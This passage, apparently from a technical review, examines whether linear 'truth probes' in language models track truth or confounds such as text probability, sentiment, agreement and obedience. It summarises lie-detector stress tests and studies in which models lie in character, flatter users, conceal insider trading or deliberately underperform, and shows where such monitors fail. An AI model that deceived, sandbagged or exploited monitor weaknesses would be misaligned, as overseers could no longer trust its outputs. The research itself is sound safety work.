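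The argument has no such consequence for ordinary factual statements, because whether Paris is in France does not depend on any probe's score. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) notes that Tarski's theorem allows truth for a language to be defined, but only in a strictly richer language. Statements about geography or medicine form a limited language that need not mention the probe, so the theorem doesn't prevent a probe from classifying all of them correctly.

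The argument applies equally to directions, nonlinear classifiers and human fact-checkers who must answer "true" or "false" to every sentence. Researchers also cannot use it to choose among the candidate features, because any probe used to classify statements as true or false, whether it tracks truth, text probability or agreement, misclassifies its own version of Jansma's sentence.

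## Separating truth from text probability and sentiment

Negated statements help separate truth from text probability. Marks and Tegmark also added a control using text that is neither true nor false. Comparable tests for sentiment are rare.

### Text probability, credence and truth

Credence is the probability a model gives to a claim being true, as distinct from the probability it gives to the claim's wording. Herrmann and Levinstein use the example "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way", which no model could reasonably fully believe. A sensible credence in this claim is 0.5, regardless of how probable its wording is.

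Credence also differs from truth, since a model can give a false claim a credence of 0.9. But a probe trained on truth labels may still recover credence. An activation depends only on the text and the model's weights, so it contains only the information about a fact that the model has computed from them. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 statements a credence of 0.8, and 800 of them are true. If nothing else in the activations indicates which 800 are true, the best possible probe gives all 1,000 the same score.

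Write T for the truth label (1 or 0), c for the credence, and e for the difference, so that T = c + e. If the credence is calibrated and already uses everything in the activation x that bears on truth, e averages zero at every value of x. Then

Cov(x, T) = Cov(x, c).

The difference of means is proportional to Cov(x, T), and linear regression multiplies the same vector by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. Both directions depend on the labels only through Cov(x, T), so replacing the truth labels with credences would not change them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets probes this way, counting a statement as a model's belief if a truth-trained probe classifies it as true, even when the statement is false.

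To separate credence from truth, researchers need statements that the model systematically gets wrong, such as misconceptions it has learned. A probe that tracks credence will rank the misconception above the correction. Probing datasets rarely contain such statements, because researchers choose facts they expect the model to get right.

Some evidence favours credence. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, the performance gap between a full linear probe and a single truth axis widens as the share of facts that a model cannot produce grows. In Lu and colleagues' alphabetical-order task, scores along the main axis predicted the model's own answer better than the correct answer in seven of eight models. For Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC was 1.000 for the model's answers and 0.706 for the correct answers. But the prompt asked for "right" or "wrong", so the axis may have tracked only the word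 that the model was about to produce.

### Labels for credence

A researcher could train a probe on credences directly, which requires no truth labels. The simplest way to get credences is to ask the model for a probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from many different responses, then checks how much of that belief's predictive performance a single stated probability recovers. The share was over 90% for the best models, but stated probabilities were much worse summaries for weak models, and much of the probing literature uses fairly small models. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction for stated confidence is nearly perpendicular to the direction of a probe for accuracy. Labels based on stated confidence may therefore lead to a different direction.

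Sampling is another way to get credence labels. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trains probes either on whether an answer is correct or on how often the model answers the question correctly across 50 samples. Counting how often the model gives each answer, right or wrong, would extend this to false claims. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 40 of 50 samples, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" gets a credence label of 0.8 and a truth label of 0.

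Any credence we measure from a model's output is the probability of some piece of text. The frequency of the answer "Sydney" is the probability of that word after the question, and the same is true of a "yes" after "Is this true?". But we can vary the text, for example by also asking "Is this false?", and keep only the part of the measurement that depends on the claim regardless of wording.

### A case where the answer is known

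Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, studied a simpler version of this problem, in which belief and text probability both have exact values. They generated sequences of letters from hidden Markov models, processes that move between hidden states and emit letters with probabilities that depend on the state. From the letters so far, one can calculate the belief state η, which lists the probability of each hidden state. The probabilities of the next letter are then

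p = ηM

where each row of M gives the letter probabilities for one state. If this map can be inverted, belief and letter probabilities are linear functions of each other, and no linear probe can determine which of them a language model represents. One of the four families of processes, called Mess3, has this property.

In other processes, different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. Suppose state A always emits F, state B always emits Q, and state C emits F or Q with equal probability. Certainty about C and an even split between A and B both give F a probability of 0.5.

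Balcells and colleagues gave six language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes. Linear probes recovered the belief states well, with a peak R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.83 and 0.99. In two families of processes, the activations predicted the belief state better than the next-letter probabilities or their logarithms did. In a third family, this depended on the settings of the process. The models therefore represented something beyond the probability of the next letter. But probes could read the letter probabilities from the same activations about equally well, so a probe for either could pick up some of the other. The belief states were also about the hidden state of a letter game rather than the truth of a claim about the world.

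In one model of how truth directions arise, truth and text probability coincide almost completely. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer network on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute. In one version, both attributes were correct in 80% of sequences, and in the rest, both were drawn at random from 20 options. The network developed a truth direction and used it to adjust its confidence in the second attribute. But the correct first attribute had a probability of 0.81, and each wrong one had a probability of 0.01, so a direction representing whether the first attribute was expected would allow the same adjustment. The experiment therefore explains why a truth direction might be useful for prediction, but it doesn't separate truth from text probability.

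### Likely text and negated statements

To test text probability by itself, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset with no facts to judge. LLaMA-13B generated up to 100 tokens of free text, such as the opening of a market report on sweaters. The final token was either the model's most likely token or its 100th most likely. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to classify 10,000 of these texts as likely or unlikely, then applied the probes to true and false statements.

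The probes were accurate on Spanish translations, where the true statements are usually the more probable ones. On other datasets they did worse than chance, especially where truth and text probability are anti-correlated. The probes had therefore learned a feature that carries over from market reports to factual statements, but on those other datasets it is negatively correlated with truth.

The anti-correlated datasets are the negated ones. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and text probability is −0.63 for negated cities and −0.89 for negated translations. If log-probabilities are normally distributed with the same spread for true and false statements, a probe that used only text probability, with its threshold halfway between the two averages, would correctly classify roughly 21% of negated cities and 3% of negated translations. Text probability alone therefore can't explain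 why the difference-of-means probe trained on cities and negated cities was 99% accurate on negated translations.

A mixture can. Suppose a probe's score is

s = τ + bz

where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and z is log-probability, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. On negated translations, the average score of true statements is 1 − 0.89b, and scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.46b. With b = 0.5, accuracy is still 99%. A probe could therefore give text probability half as much weight as truth and pass this test. The training data probably kept the weight lower, since truth and text probability are almost uncorrelated in cities and negated cities together, but the high accuracy doesn't confirm this.

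Marks and Tegmark also found an effect of the likely-text direction that they could not explain. They took the difference between LLaMA-2-13B's average activations on likely and unlikely text and added it to the activations for false Spanish translations. This moved the model's true-or-false answers 70% of the way to those for true translations, compared with 85% for the best truth direction. Perhaps the model relies partly on text probability when it labels translations, or the two directions overlap. Either would make it harder to treat the truth direction as independent of text probability.

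The city statements can't separate text probability from the association between a city and its country either. "Paris" makes "France" more probable with or without "not", so the direction that reverses under negation could encode either feature. Separating them requires statements whose probability changes while the association stays the same. A researcher can use examples in the prompt to make a false answer more probable, as *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* does.

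*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses plausible-sounding false claims that people believed in an earlier era. A probe that separated these from other false claims was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe, which suggests that the two detect different properties. According to the paper, however, its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

Text probability can also affect a truth probe's accuracy when it isn't the feature the probe detects. Haller and colleagues found that true and false statements become harder to separate as their wording becomes less probable. In a factorial design, this is an interaction between truth and text probability, because truth has a smaller effect on the activations of improbable text. Even a probe that detected only truth would then do worse on improbable text, so a drop in accuracy there doesn't establish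 that the probe was detecting text probability.

### The sentiment direction

Researchers have found sentiment directions with much the same methods used to find truth directions. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied small GPT-2 and Pythia models using short artificial film reviews. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, five methods found similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. On real film reviews, removing the sentiment direction eliminated 76% of the models' above-chance accuracy at classifying sentiment. Removing it only at commas caused nearly half of that loss, so the models were storing a summary of each clause on its punctuation. Truth probes often use activations at the closing full stop, which could also contain a summary of sentiment.

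Tigges and colleagues also found that negation reverses sentiment. In "You never fail", the sentiment score of "fail" starts out negative and becomes positive after several layers. Across 27 examples, between 78% and 100% of scores changed sign, depending on the method. Adding negated statements to the training data helps separate truth from text probability, but not necessarily from sentiment, because negation can flip sentiment along with truth.

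Sentiment probably doesn't explain why truth probes transfer between statements about cities and statements about translations, because most of those statements are neutral. But training on neutral statements does nothing to make a probe insensitive to sentiment. If the encoding directions for truth and sentiment aren't orthogonal, even a probe that points exactly along truth's encoding direction will score pleasant and unpleasant statements differently.

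Later work suggests that sentiment is represented along more than one direction. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote a good and a bad outcome for each of 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation. They phrased each outcome in eight ways, for example formally, casually or for children. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average difference between good and bad outcomes pointed in nearly the same direction for new events as for the training events, with median cosines above 0.95. But this shared direction accounted for 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical difference between an individual good outcome and its bad counterpart. Some of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience.

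*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) derives an axis from stories about nine emotions and likewise concludes that this axis is not the only direction that carries sentiment. Removing one sentiment direction from the activations therefore doesn't guarantee that a truth probe is free of sentiment.

### Truth and valence in the same model

Few studies directly compare truth and sentiment in the same model. Schouten and Bloem found separate directions for the two on COPA, but only for that dataset's sentence pairs. Lu and colleagues come closest to a general test, and they propose that a single axis encodes both what is good and what is true.

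Scores on the judgement axis, which is derived from verdicts on value statements, correlate very highly with scores on the valence and truth axes. The axes themselves are much less similar. In Qwen2.5-14B, the entries of the judgement vector have a correlation of 0.556 with those of the valence vector and 0.640 with those of the truth vector. Across all eight models, these vector correlations range from 0.33 to 0.80.

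Different directions may read the same feature, as with Roger's twenty probes, so scores on different axes can agree this closely. The high correlations may therefore reflect how little besides the verdict varied within each task.

Lu and colleagues compare valence and truth each with the judgement axis. The vector correlations, 0.556 and 0.640, only loosely constrain the correlation between the valence and truth vectors, which could be anything from −0.28 to 0.99. The alphabetical facts were also emotionally neutral, so truth and pleasantness never varied independently in the same statements.

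### A truth-by-sentiment design

A better test would cross the two features. Here is one set of sentences:

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| True | The crew of Apollo 11 came home safely. | The crew of Apollo 1 died in a fire. |
| False | The crew of Apollo 1 came home safely. | The crew of Apollo 11 died in a fire. |

Each mission and each ending appears once in a true sentence and once in a false one, so neither alone indicates whether a sentence is true. A researcher would need many such sets, and should keep all the sentences about one event on the same side of the split between training and test data, as Du and colleagues did. The researcher would also want to check that the model registers the sentiment. In a check of this kind in *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a Llama model with 1 billion parameters responded in the right direction to only 79% of good-news prompts.

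Now apply a probe trained on neutral statements. The table gives the scores that different hypotheses predict, without noise.

| What the probe reads | True, pleasant | True, unpleasant | False, pleasant | False, unpleasant | AUROC for truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sentiment | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Truth plus half as much sentiment | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
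| Truth and sentiment equally | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.88 |
| Truth, with its sign reversed in unpleasant sentences | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

As in Klein's example, the AUROC doesn't distinguish a probe that responds only to truth from one that also responds to a second feature. The researcher has to compare the probe's scores on pleasant and unpleasant sentences with the same truth value. These scores should be equal if the probe responds only to truth.

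A probe can give unequal scores even if its direction is correct. If truth and sentiment have encoding directions of equal length and a cosine of 0.5, a probe pointing exactly along truth's direction also gives the scores 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. With a balanced design, the researcher can calculate both features' encoding directions from the average activations in the four cells, then check whether the probe matches truth's direction or leans towards sentiment's.

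The same calculation would test Lu and colleagues' proposal. If the model had only one axis for "good" and "true", the two encoding directions would coincide, and no linear probe could respond to truth while ignoring sentiment. Running the test with and without asking the model for a verdict would show whether the request moves the two directions closer together.

The true sentences are probably also more likely as text, so text probability remains a problem. Adding a negated version of each sentence helps. If negation reverses sentiment, the resulting eight sentences cover every combination of truth, pleasantness, and whether the mission and the ending belong together. The researcher would still have to measure each sentence's text probability and sentiment, because "The crew of Apollo 11 did not die in a fire" is true but an odd thing to write, and not especially pleasant.

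## Separating truth from agreement and obedience

Agreement is harder to pin down than sentiment because a reply can agree with several different things. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". This answer might match:

- the belief of the user, who has just suggested Sydney;
- the belief of a character the model is playing;
- common opinion, since many people think Sydney is the capital;
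- an instruction, such as a request to answer every question wrongly.

Obedience means matching an instruction. Each of the four can correlate with truth in a probe's training data, and ruling out one does not rule out the others.

### Wrong answers for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer differently depending on a name in the prompt. The models learned to answer correctly when the name was "Alice" and to make one particular mistake when it was "Bob". In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he calls "37 + 15 = 62" true. Asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, he says yes if it lies east of Greenwich. Training eight base models on each of 12 datasets gave 96 such models.

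Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on Alice's prompts alone, where the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the two are again perfectly aliased. Bob's prompts separate them on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. On those questions, the outputs of probes in the middle layers still mostly matched the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where probe performance on Alice's prompts was close to its best, a rule that requires no examples of Bob's mistakes.

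They compared each probe's AUROC with a floor, set by a probe trained on Bob's answers, and a ceiling, set by a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best probe reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87.

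Probes trained on Bob's prompts to predict Bob's answers did not match the model's output on Alice's prompts either. The middle layers therefore seem to represent both answers regardless of which name is in the prompt, and the training labels determine which answer a probe predicts.

Mallen and colleagues taught the models Bob's mistakes by training only a small set of added weights. This may have helped the probes, because it could leave the original knowledge intact and introduce the mistake late in processing. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best probe's recovery in the harder test fell from 76% to 69%, so the lighter training explains at most a little of the result.

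Some prompts also ask what the named person thinks, such as whether Bob thinks a city is in the Northern Hemisphere. If Bob is wrong, the correct answer to this question differs from the fact about the city. The best probe recovered 92% of the gap on the hemisphere questions, so it was tracking the fact about the city.

### True and false answers in the same role

Unlike Bob, who is only a name attached to a mistake, a flat-earther has a whole set of beliefs that a model has encountered in its training text. Maximilian von Klinski and colleagues used 15 such characters in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, including an astrologer, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. A short system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, assigned the role. Three models each answered 1,486 questions twice, truthfully as the default assistant and falsely in character,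 for a total of 8,916 replies.

Most existing probes separated the true replies from the false ones well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false reply came after a character prompt and every true reply after "You are a helpful assistant", so a probe could have succeeded by detecting the prompt. To remove this cue, von Klinski and colleagues placed both replies after the same character prompt. The conspiracy theorist's prompt, for instance, came before both a statement that the Moon landing was real and a statement that the government faked it.

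In this shared-persona test, the true reply is the one that breaks character. The AUROC of one older probe, which reads the model's answer to the follow-up question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The model would not normally write the true reply in that role, but this mismatch does not explain the drop, because the same probe scored 0.991 when both replies followed the helpful-assistant prompt and the false one was out of character.

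### Setting truth against one rival at a time

Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that the probes were tracking features that usually accompany truth. They built three datasets in which the true answer always loses on one of these features:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains a long quiz in which wrong answers earn points and most of the earlier answers are wrong. The model then gives the next wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.
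- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a sum in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets, as "(13)", and the wrong one in square brackets, as "[11]".

The table gives the AUROC for truth of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Each reply after its own prompt | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
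|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Plain facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts in chat format and forced-opposite questions (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

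On the compliance test, the two probes trained on plain facts ranked a wrong answer in the requested brackets above a correct answer in the wrong brackets about nine times out of ten. Their training data may explain why. In the chat version, the user says "Please state a fact", so every true statement obeys the user, every false one disobeys, and the labels cannot separate truth from obedience. The plain version contains no instruction, so its labels do not determine how the probe should respond to obedience.

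The probe in the fourth row had by far the largest training set, with almost 130,000 replies, but the lowest compliance score. More examples do not help if the two features always vary together in them. Text probability is less likely to explain why the plain-fact probes failed, since both passed the likelihood test. They may instead have detected errors in general, and the wrong brackets may have been a more conspicuous error than the wrong sum.

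The prompt in the likelihood test labels the correct answer to each question as the "factual assessment", so a probe could get a perfect score by checking whether the reply matches the labelled answer. A high score is still good evidence that a probe does not simply follow text probability, but it is weaker evidence that the probe tracks the model's own knowledge.

### Adding questions where obedience requires a falsehood

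The new probe's training data includes what von Klinski and colleagues call forced-opposite questions. For example, a system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set contains both answers, with "Yes" labelled true and "No" labelled false. In every such example, the true answer disobeys the instruction. It is also improbable, since the models gave the false answer more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability.

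The new forced-opposite questions constrain the probe as negated statements do. If truth and obedience go together in the ordinary facts, a probe can classify them correctly while responding mostly to obedience. In the forced-opposite questions, the two features take opposite values, so a probe that classifies both kinds of example correctly must respond more strongly to truth than to obedience.

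As in Klein's example, a perfect AUROC on the compliance test doesn't mean that obedience has no effect on the score. To measure that effect, a researcher could add correct answers in the correct brackets and wrong answers in the wrong brackets, then compare scores between answers with the same truth value.

The fitting method also affects how much of obedience's encoding direction remains in the probe. Forced-opposite questions make up a third of the training data, so truth and obedience still have a correlation of about 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A difference-of-means probe would keep a third of obedience's direction. Von Klinski and colleagues used logistic regression, which can reduce that share further because it is fitted to classify every example correctly.

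They also changed the probe one step at a time. Reading activations at the marker that ends the reply, instead of at the last token of the statement, raised the plain-fact probe's shared-persona score from 0.607 to 0.898. Switching to chat format changed that score little. Adding forced-opposite questions, even without the new topic of chemical symbols, then raised the shared-persona score from 0.885 to 0.975 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. So most of the improvement on personas came from reading a different token, while the improvement on compliance came from the new questions.

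The plain-fact probe's poor persona scores may also be due largely to the layer at which it was read, rather than to personas. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black applied a probe trained on plain text to chat-formatted statements in the same Llama model. Its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but at chance level between layers 24 and 30. Von Klinski and colleagues read the plain-fact probe at layer 18.

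They acknowledge that the new probe's perfect scores are unsurprising, since they built its training data to separate truth from the features in the tests. Its success with the characters is better evidence, because its training data included no characters. Its performance varied between characters, though, and its shared-persona score for the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3 27B was 0.693.

On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the three tests but only 0.171 in the shared-persona test. Passing all three tests therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe tracks truth in a new setting, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounding features probably remain. The low score may arise because the model answers the follow-up question in character. A flat-earther who says that the Earth is round is lying from their own point of view. The Nora prompt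 may not have the same effect because it describes only one private belief about a sum.

### Sycophantic and sincere agreement

An honest model also agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that detects sycophancy must distinguish agreement with a false claim from agreement with a true one. A probe trained only to separate sycophantic replies from corrections could succeed just by detecting agreement.

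In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply repeated it. Repeating a true claim counted as genuine agreement, and repeating a false one as sycophantic agreement. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion. To find a direction for each kind of agreement, they subtracted the average activation for all other replies from the average for that kind. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. In the middle layers, the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with AUROCs above 0.97. They conclude that the model represents sycophantic and genuine agreement separately.

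However, a model with one direction for agreement and a perpendicular one for the truth of the user's claim would produce the same pattern. If the two effects add up and all four combinations are equally common, the difference of means points along agreement plus truth for genuine agreement and along agreement minus truth for sycophantic agreement. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had the same arrangement, so the same formula gives the cosine here. It is 0.99 if the truth direction is 7% as long as the agreement direction, and 0.07 if it is 93% as long. The change from early to middle layers could therefore mean only that the model represents agreement in earlier layers than the truth of the claim.

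In this two-feature model, the axes "genuine agreement" and "sycophantic agreement" are rotated versions of "agreement" and "truth", formed by taking their sum and difference. Vennemeyer and colleagues mainly asked whether there is a single agreement feature that ignores truth, and their results exclude it. But the geometry can't determine which pair of axes the language model uses. When they removed each direction in turn, the other kind of agreement remained detectable in the later layers. The two-feature model also predicts this, because the sum and difference are perpendicular when the original directions are equally long.

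Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used the same data to train sycophancy probes for Llama-3.1-8B. Genuine agreements made up 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, so a probe that detected only agreement would misclassify them. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on new examples from the training topics and 0.879 on arithmetic. They note that they did not test whether the probes were just detecting that a reply echoed the user.

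The reported figures allow a partial check of whether the probe detects only agreement. Such a probe would rank sycophantic replies above the 71% of negatives that correct the user and tie them with the 29% that genuinely agree, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.855. The actual score was 0.976, well above this. Even a probe that separated sycophancy from corrections perfectly would need an AUROC of about 0.92 between sycophantic and genuine agreement to reach that score.

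The arithmetic result is less convincing. If the arithmetic examples had the same mix, the AUROC for distinguishing the two kinds of agreement could be as low as 0.58. The probe may therefore have learned to recognize false claims about cities and companies, while detecting little except agreement in arithmetic.

In the sycophancy dataset from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), the assistant always agrees with the user. The two conversations in each pair differ only in whether the user's claim is true, so a probe can't use agreement to tell them apart. The false version swaps in an answer that is true of someone else, such as "United States Marine Corps" for a person who served in the Army. But a sycophancy probe trained on these pairs is a truth probe for the user's claim with its sign reversed. Because the dataset has no replies that disagree, the labels don't determine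 how the probe would score one.

The wording of a reply can also reveal sycophancy. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier that used only the replies' words came within 0.03 AUROC of the activation probe for Gemma-3-12B and within 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B. The activations may therefore add little to what a reader could detect from the text.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares a sycophancy direction with a truth direction from earlier work and reports an average similarity of −0.22. The two-feature model predicts a negative value because its sycophancy direction is agreement minus truth. Many other arrangements would also give a small negative value, so the result is only weak support for the model.

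### Whose truth should a probe track?

When a model plays a flat-earther, "The Earth is flat" is false but matches the character's belief. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie because it contradicts the model's default belief, which they define as what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They check this belief by sampling five answers to each question. They use this standard because a false answer can mislead a user whether or not the model gave it in character.

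This definition suits a monitor that detects false content, but not one that detects deception by a character. If the flat-earther tells a customer that the Earth is round in order to sell a globe, the character is lying even though the statement is true. Fiction raises a similar problem. The Harry Potter wizard is asked whether a winged horse is a living animal, and the answer depends on which world the question is about.

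Von Klinski and colleagues also discarded every question that the default assistant got wrong, so default belief and truth have the same label throughout the dataset. Most of the true answers, such as that the Moon landing was real, are also widely accepted. The new probe's scores show that it does not simply follow the character, but it could be tracking truth, the assistant's default belief, or what is widely accepted.

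Further training can change a model's default beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures such as Darwin, and measured the change on a scale where a model's average false statement scores 0 and its average true statement scores 1. Scores for claims that the figure believed but that are now known to be false rose by only 0.05, and the model defended these claims 14% of the time when challenged. A more intensive method, which also trains the model on descriptions of itself in character, raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time.

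The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. After this training, probe scores rose by 0.28 for false claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible. Sturgeon and colleagues measured this rise with a new probe fitted to the retrained model, but the original probe showed a rise at least as large, so refitting did not create it. If the model's default belief changed, a probe that tracks default belief should register the change, but one that tracks the facts should not.

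These results can't be compared directly with those of von Klinski and colleagues. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's turn, so they measured how the model represents claims it reads while in character, whereas the false replies in von Klinski and colleagues' dataset are the model's own.

A truth direction may partly represent the kind of person who is speaking. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) describes small models trained on arithmetic from four simulated agents. Probes were better at predicting whether a model would answer truthfully when the truthful agents formed a recognizable group. A model trained on ordinary text could similarly group reliable writers, and a probe might then detect that the text sounds like one of them.

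A researcher can measure present-day truth and a historical figure's belief separately. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote statements for all four combinations of the two. Regressing the activations on both labels would give each feature its own encoding direction, and a monitor could then report a score for each.

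## Truth directions shared by many domains and by few

Researchers disagree about whether a model has one general truth direction or a separate one for each domain. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Zhuofan Ying and three colleagues propose that a model's activation space contains some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain may find a mixture of these.

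### Five types of truth and two unusual lies

Five of their datasets each cover one type of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. For the first four types, the language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote true claims and turned them into false ones. The ethical judgements come from an older dataset. Three further datasets contain lies that a model told while playing a role, concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a test. In the last two, the truth conflicts with what the user wants.

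For sycophantic lying, the researchers first asked the model science questions to learn its own answers. They then repeated the questions with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the user favoured a different answer and the model switched to it. It counts as honest if the user favoured the model's original answer and the model repeated it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot separate lies from honest replies by detecting agreement.

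In expectation-inverted lying, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the reply is a true or false statement. The true statement counts as the lie because the user expects a false one.

The main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers averaged the layer 33 activations over each reply and trained logistic regression probes on these averages. The probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on new examples from their own domain. Probes for any of the five truth types transferred well to the other four but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe. The researchers conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it.

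The reversed labels complicate this conclusion. A probe that tracked only whether a statement is true would have an AUROC near 0 on the expectation-inverted dataset, since every true statement there is labelled a lie. A score of 0.55 looks more like a mixture of truth and obedience. For four of the truth types, the user says "Please tell me a fact", so the true reply is also the obedient one. If truth and obedience are about equally strong features, their effects on a difference-of-means probe nearly cancel when they are opposed, as the effects of truth and "the first number is bigger" seemed to do in Marks and Tegmark's 70B probe. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 when tested on the truth types, so it partly tracked truth with the sign reversed.

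The general direction found by the jointly trained probe can't represent truth alone either. To do well on every dataset, the probe has to rank true statements above false ones when the user asks for a fact, and false above true when the user asks for dishonesty. A probe for whether the reply does what the user asked would produce both rankings, but obedience can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't separate the two kinds of reply in the sycophancy dataset.

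A weak truth signal may be a more ordinary explanation for the failure on sycophancy. The model changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and more often when it had been unsure. The researchers kept only examples where its original answer had a probability above 0.5, and got similar results when they instead kept only those where it was correct. Even so, these questions probably produce a weaker truth signal than "A triangle has three sides".

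### Comparing probes by their scores

Most pairs of probes had an ordinary cosine similarity near zero, including pairs that transferred well. The researchers therefore used Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For two probe directions a and b, and the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, it is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the scores. Suppose truth adds 1 or −1 to both of two coordinates, and each coordinate also has independent noise with variance 0.25. If each probe reads a different coordinate, the probes are at right angles and their ordinary cosine is 0, but their Mahalanobis cosine is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

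Ordinary cosine similarity gives equal weight to all 8,192 dimensions of the activation, although the activations in these datasets vary appreciably along fewer than 100. Probe weights along the remaining dimensions change the angle between two probes but hardly affect their scores. The Mahalanobis cosine between each probe and one trained on the test domain explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

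Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the relationship is nearly linear. Let s be the difference between a probe's mean scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the scores in each class are normally distributed and the classes are the same size, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the probe trained on the test domain separates the classes almost perfectly, the Mahalanobis cosine is approximately s/√(4 + s²).

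| Gap s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Both quantities level off at similar rates as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. Over most of the range, the AUROC is about 0.5 plus 0.56 times the Mahalanobis cosine.

The expression s/√(4 + s²) equals the correlation between a probe's score and the true/false label. A nearly perfect reference probe is a stand-in for the label, so the measure reflects how well the other probe's scores match the labels, which is almost what the AUROC measures. It is therefore unsurprising that the relationship also holds for other models and for gender classification, with R² above 0.93 in every condition that Ying and colleagues tested. R² falls to 0.79 when the reference is a difference-of-means probe. Computing the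 measure also requires labelled data from the test domain, so it can't replace a transfer test.

A high Mahalanobis cosine doesn't show that two probes read the same feature, because Σ is specific to a dataset. In Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, perfect probes for the true bit and the prescribed answer would have a Mahalanobis cosine of 1 on ally prompts and −1 on rival prompts.
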